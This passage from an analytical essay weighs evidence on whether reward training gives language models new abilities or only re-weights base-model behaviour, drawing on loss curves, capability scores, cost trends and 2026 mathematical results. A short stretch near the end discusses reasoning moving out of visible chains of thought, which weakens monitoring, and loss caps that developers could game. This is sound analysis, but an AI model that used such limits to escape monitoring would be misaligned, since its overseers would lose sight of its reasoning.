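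METR's observation matches the new-behaviour view's prediction for test-time compute, but a new model usually comes with a new base model. Outsiders also don't know how long the attempts in training were, so if a model keeps improving up to ten million tokens, an evaluator can't tell whether it is extrapolating or was trained at that length.

Real extrapolation would still bear on amortised search, because a model can't have stored the results of million-token searches if none of its training attempts were that long. It would have to be carrying out some procedure, such as recording what it has tried and returning to the most promising idea, for more rounds than training required. The model might have learned this procedure in pretraining, with rewards only making it reliable. Or it might be making repeated attempts within one long answer and picking the best, in which case best-of-N sampling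 with the same total compute should do about as well.

Testing these explanations requires scores for the base model and the trained model over the same range of compute budgets. It would help if evaluators published the whole curve of performance against compute, as Brown recommends in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026). He argues that a single benchmark score hides how much a model's performance depends on compute.

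### Did higher spending buy the progress?

If most recent gains came from letting models think for longer, then reward training directly contributed less than benchmark scores suggest. Ord argues that this was true of the first reasoning models. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the model it was probably developed from. At the same answer length, the older model scored only slightly below the reasoning model's trend. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

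The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence for re-weighting. The older model had already had its own later training, so the gap between the models leaves out whatever that training added. Ord also credits reward training with making the longer chains useful. Reward training and longer chains each contributed only because of the other, so dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary. The division matters more for the economics, because a company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model.

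Rising costs don't necessarily mean that progress comes from models thinking longer, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs also rise because models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If an AI system does a one-hour task for $5 and later does an eight-hour task for $40, its cost has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the human cost. If the eight-hour task instead costs $400, half of the $800 a person would charge, the system is using more compute for the same amount of work.

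Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* gives its conclusion in the title. A comment on the essay suggests checking this by comparing how fast costs double with how fast task length doubles. If both double every four months, the cost relative to human work stays the same. If costs double every three months while task length still doubles every four, that relative cost doubles every year, and people would soon be cheaper.

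Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task, at its highest setting, on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark that an untrained person would solve for $3. Forethought estimated in its essay that costs were falling about fourfold a year, at which rate o3's cost would take five years to reach the human level. Epoch AI later estimated that costs fall five to ten times a year, which would shorten this to 3 to 4.5 years. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

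Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The fall in costs also has several causes, including faster chips and more efficient software, so reward training can't explain all of it.

Further training can sometimes replace compute at test time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) describes a small model that the forecasting company Mantic trained to predict events. It was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, and each forecast cost a fifteenth as much. Amortised search should produce savings of this kind, although here the saving covers only the one skill that Mantic trained.

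## The record of the leading laboratories, 2022 to 2026

The models that leading companies sell have had far more reward training than the open models used in most experiments, but the companies seldom publish anything about the base models they build on. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released several years of pretraining losses. From 2023 to 2025, the losses of OpenAI's base models barely changed while its products improved a great deal. In 2026, both improved. Comparing the two periods gives a rough test, at full scale, of the competing predictions about returns to compute.

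### The claim that pretraining had reached a plateau

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Later that year, Ord argued that the scaling of pretraining had stalled.

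Łukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a podcast interview in November 2025. According to a summary reposted in *The Open Road* (2025), he thought that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but that OpenAI had moved towards smaller, more efficient ones for economic reasons, because it needed its processors to serve users once ChatGPT became popular. He expected very large training runs to return in 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) recalls making a similar point throughout 2025, calling pretraining "boring" but not plateauing.

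A plateau in the record could therefore mean that extra compute no longer produced better base models, or only that companies had stopped putting better ones into their products.

### What the loss records contain

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed, held-out sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The figure then stayed close to 0.90 until late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5 at 0.876. In 2026 it fell below 0.8. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

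GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it assigns the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-0.904}$, or about 40%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens of this code, the newer base model assigns the true text a probability about 1.6 million times higher on average. If something similar holds for correct solutions to hard problems, many that were too rare for reward training to find in 2024 have since become common enough.

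*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. But the slower rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 a year over the two years to o3. So loss fell more slowly between GPT-4 and o3 than the fit implies, and the pace in 2026 was about double the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

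Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's own losses. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Kaplan's essay in the Chinese technology magazine 机器之心, lists the individual points and describes the curve as much steeper in 2026.

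Going by those points, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and by about 0.04 a year from then until November. Part of this doubling comes from switching to unreleased models, which appear on the chart before they would have reached the public. Among released models alone, the pace hardly changed. The sevenfold acceleration was found for OpenAI's base models on OpenAI's code, and Anthropic's record supports it only weakly.

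### Equal losses, unequal models

The flat years work as a natural experiment because OpenAI kept improving its products while its base models, by this measure, did not improve. In the most striking case, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Both scores come from Kaplan's essay. They are on Anthropic's internal version (AECI) of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores in this table are Anthropic's, not Epoch AI's:

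| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

On Epoch AI's scale, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model than GPT-4o but no comparable training in reasoning, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's largest gain at constant loss came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model.

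Something after pretraining added a lot of usable capability. The comparison doesn't isolate reward training, because o1 and o3 also write much longer chains of thought, and their fine-tuning may have differed from GPT-4o's. Equal losses don't guarantee equivalent base models either. If OpenAI had added worked reasoning to the pretraining text, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo, the loss on the company's own code might barely have changed. Chen and colleagues also found that coverage, which matters more for reward training, can get worse while the loss improves.

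Supporters of re-weighting can accept a gain of 22 points, since they allow for large gains if the base model could already reason well on occasion. They have more trouble explaining why the improvement continued for so long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all the company's progress in that time to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Willison (2026) felt that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had passed a threshold in November 2025, after which many harder coding problems became solvable. This was before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply.

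After three years, GPT-4's successors had not obviously reached any ceiling that the base model might set on what reward training can do. This is moderately good evidence for the new-behaviour view, but it would be better if the scores had come from a fixed base model with a fixed amount of test-time compute.

### When each laboratory sped up

Trends in capability allow a second check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI); a separate index of mathematics benchmarks; the length of task that models complete half the time; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

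On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described progress best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with these limits. There is also little WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

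This pattern is consistent with reward training being the cause. Progress sped up in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and OpenAI's base models were not getting noticeably better at predicting text at the time. Epoch AI cautions that test-time compute, reinforcement learning and written reasoning all increased within the same few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. The WeirdML result also somewhat supports Ord's expectation that reward training would improve models more narrowly than pretraining did.

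In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread dating from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled, which put its models at the front of the field, so the trend for the best models became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when it scaled reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the field as a whole did not double its rate twice.

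METR offers a competing explanation for Anthropic's break. It estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributes most of that speedup to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

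dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. A larger base model could cause a jump, whereas a lasting change in slope needs an ongoing cause.

nostalgebraist's account has the advantage of explaining two similar breaks with one cause, and nobody credits the 2024 break to AI research assistants, which were too weak then. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, so the account requires Anthropic's reinforcement learning to have stayed small for most of that year. Anthropic's loss also fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between that model and Mythos Preview in April 2026, which means the company's base models were improving around the time of its break. OpenAI's break in 2024 is much cleaner evidence about reward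 training, because its loss was flat.

### Two readings of 2026

Pachocki thinks that abilities come from pretraining, and that the many other techniques are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He links particular losses to particular abilities. At a loss of 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, they could make good use of a chain of thought, which made the later reasoning models possible. Major advances in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

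The idea has some history at OpenAI. Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company, says the GPT-4.5 team treated pretraining as compression and expected small improvements in loss to produce large changes in behaviour. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki described reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models". He also reported that better pretraining had made models much smarter even when they did not reason in words. This last observation supports his case best, because a longer chain of thought can't explain the success of a model that answers at once.

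The list of thresholds is weaker support. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing both, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-4o and o3 are also on the same side of every threshold. Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its loss. His forecast of new abilities below 0.70 is a better test because he made it in advance, though it doesn't specify the abilities. At the rate Cotra and colleagues fitted, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half months of progress from 0.70.

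Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan gives three reasons why that would fail:

- Loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.
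- A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining.
- Companies would respond with smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, or even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Kaplan's third reason, which bears most directly on the dispute about re-weighting, depends on a company being able to make up for a weaker base model with more reward training. If the base model set a firm ceiling, that substitution would soon stop working, and a limit on loss would be more effective than Kaplan believes.

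Anthropic's scores from 2026 show both influences at work:

| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (autumn) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

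Models with lower losses mostly scored higher, as Pachocki would expect. But Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points while its loss barely changed, and Opus 5.5 beat August's unreleased model despite having a worse base model. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the unreleased model but scored 3.6 points more. The August model may not have finished its later training, which would also show how much that training matters.

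November's large drop in loss did not bring an unusual jump in capability either. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares the 6.9-point gain over Fable 5.2 to the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a commenter there calculates that the same pace would have reached 185 by mid-November anyway.

OpenAI's figures give no stable exchange rate between loss and capability either. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o for a drop in loss of 0.028. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, from 149 to 176.4, even with whatever extra reward training GPT-6.2 Astra received. (Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in the best internal ones, so comparisons between the companies are less reliable than comparisons within each.)

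### How much of the progress comes without a better base model?

Open models allow an actual estimate, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and fitted

$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the base model, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and $t$ is the release date. The last coefficient, $c$, is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that progress (35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss.

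Besides reinforcement learning, that half includes longer chains of thought, fine-tuning on the output of stronger models, and any change in pretraining data that improves reasoning without lowering the loss. The equation also treats the two contributions as separate, so it can't represent cases where a better base model makes reward training more effective. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' models. Still, the figure is evidence against the view that either the loss or the later training explains nearly everything.

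### Other explanations for 2026

Kaiser's account suggests that OpenAI postponed better base models for lack of processors, then released several in quick succession. GPT-4.5 supports this, because OpenAI had it by February 2025 and its base model had a loss of 0.876, about the level that Mowshowitz reads off the chart for GPT-5.5 a year later. The first part of the fall in loss in 2026 could therefore just be older progress reaching ordinary products. But delay can't account for the rest of the fall, because a straight line from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 would reach only about 0.845 by November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761.

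Larger training runs don't seem to be the main cause either, at least at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan attributes the progress mainly to better algorithms. Similarly, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the much smaller company Magic, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Pachocki notes that AI systems have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. If those systems are reward-trained, some of the improvement in base models may come indirectly from reward training.

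OpenAI's test uses code, and recent models are trained on more code than earlier ones, which Ord argues confounds the comparison. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that the sample is also small. Ivanov's results weaken the objection about code, because open models' losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together, and the choice of text did not affect the main estimate. These results support the measure in general, but they can't rule out an effect peculiar to OpenAI's codebase.

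OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for this. A switch to longer tokens could have hidden some improvement in 2024, because it divides the same total loss among fewer tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, for example, its loss per token is 0.91 when the passage has 110 tokens and 0.95 when it has 105. The change wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 if both used the same tokens.

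Even an accurate loss is hard to interpret, because some of the text is unpredictable for any model and nobody knows how much. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 on OpenAI's sample removed 47% of the avoidable error if a perfect predictor would score 0.6, but 24% if it would score 0.3.

**Architecture.** *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once before predicting each token. This allows more computation per token without more weights, which could lower the model's loss and let it work out more before writing anything. draganover also collects evidence that models with better base models can do more without a chain of thought. If the report is right, some of the reasoning that o1 had to write down may now take place inside the network. The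 improvement would still come from pretraining, but from the architecture rather than from knowing more text.

**Better base models may make reward training more effective.** This explanation doesn't require the figures to be wrong, and it fits the rest of the evidence well. In the earlier re-weighting example with β at 0.2, reward training raised a success rate of one in a million to only 0.015%, but raised one in a thousand to 13%. A user would barely notice a base model improving from the first starting rate to the second, but after the same reward training, the better model solves the problem about 850 times as often. A first success is also much easier to find at the higher starting rate, because about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, compared with one in 62,500 at the lower rate.

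Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of effect on a smaller scale, where a larger starting model had a higher performance ceiling under the same recipe. If the effect also occurs at the leading companies, Pachocki can be right that better prediction made the progress of 2026 possible, and Kaplan can also be right that much of what users gained doesn't show up in the loss. In that case, the credit can't be divided cleanly between the two stages, just as it can't be divided cleanly between reward training and longer chains of thought.

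### The mathematical results

AI systems solved a series of open mathematical problems in 2026. In an early case described in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that had been open for 60 years. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified the proof. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results, and that OpenAI's staff saw solutions to long-standing problems arrive in their internal messages. In early December, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a headline with Faisal's article.

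These results show that reasoning models can do more than retrieve solutions people have already written. Memorisation explains much of Qwen's score on MATH-500, but a model can't have memorised a correct proof of something nobody had proved. The results also make it hard to argue that the gains from training are mostly stylistic.

These results are weaker evidence about where the ability came from. A proof that is new to mathematics can still fit the re-weighting view, because a model can combine familiar steps into a new proof, and that proof may already have had a small probability before reward training. Suppose a reward-trained model completes a certain proof once in a hundred attempts. A base-model rate of one in ten million would fit re-weighting, while a rate of one in 10³⁰ would be strong evidence for new behaviour, but mathematicians would see the same published proof in both cases.

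To distinguish the two possibilities, a study would have to give the base model the same problems and tools as the trained model, and state the number of attempts allowed. Nobody has published this comparison. Proofs that a computer can check would suit it, because lucky guesses, which complicated the AIME results, would not pass.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI had been training models to reason since 2023, and the most important results came only after its base models improved, which favours Pachocki's account. But the company was presumably also doing more reinforcement learning by then, and the Erdős result came months before GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics in particular but had not made this a priority. The ability must then have carried over largely from more general training. The new-behaviour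 view predicts such transfer for procedures learned through rewards, but one would also expect it from a base model that had become better at predicting everything.
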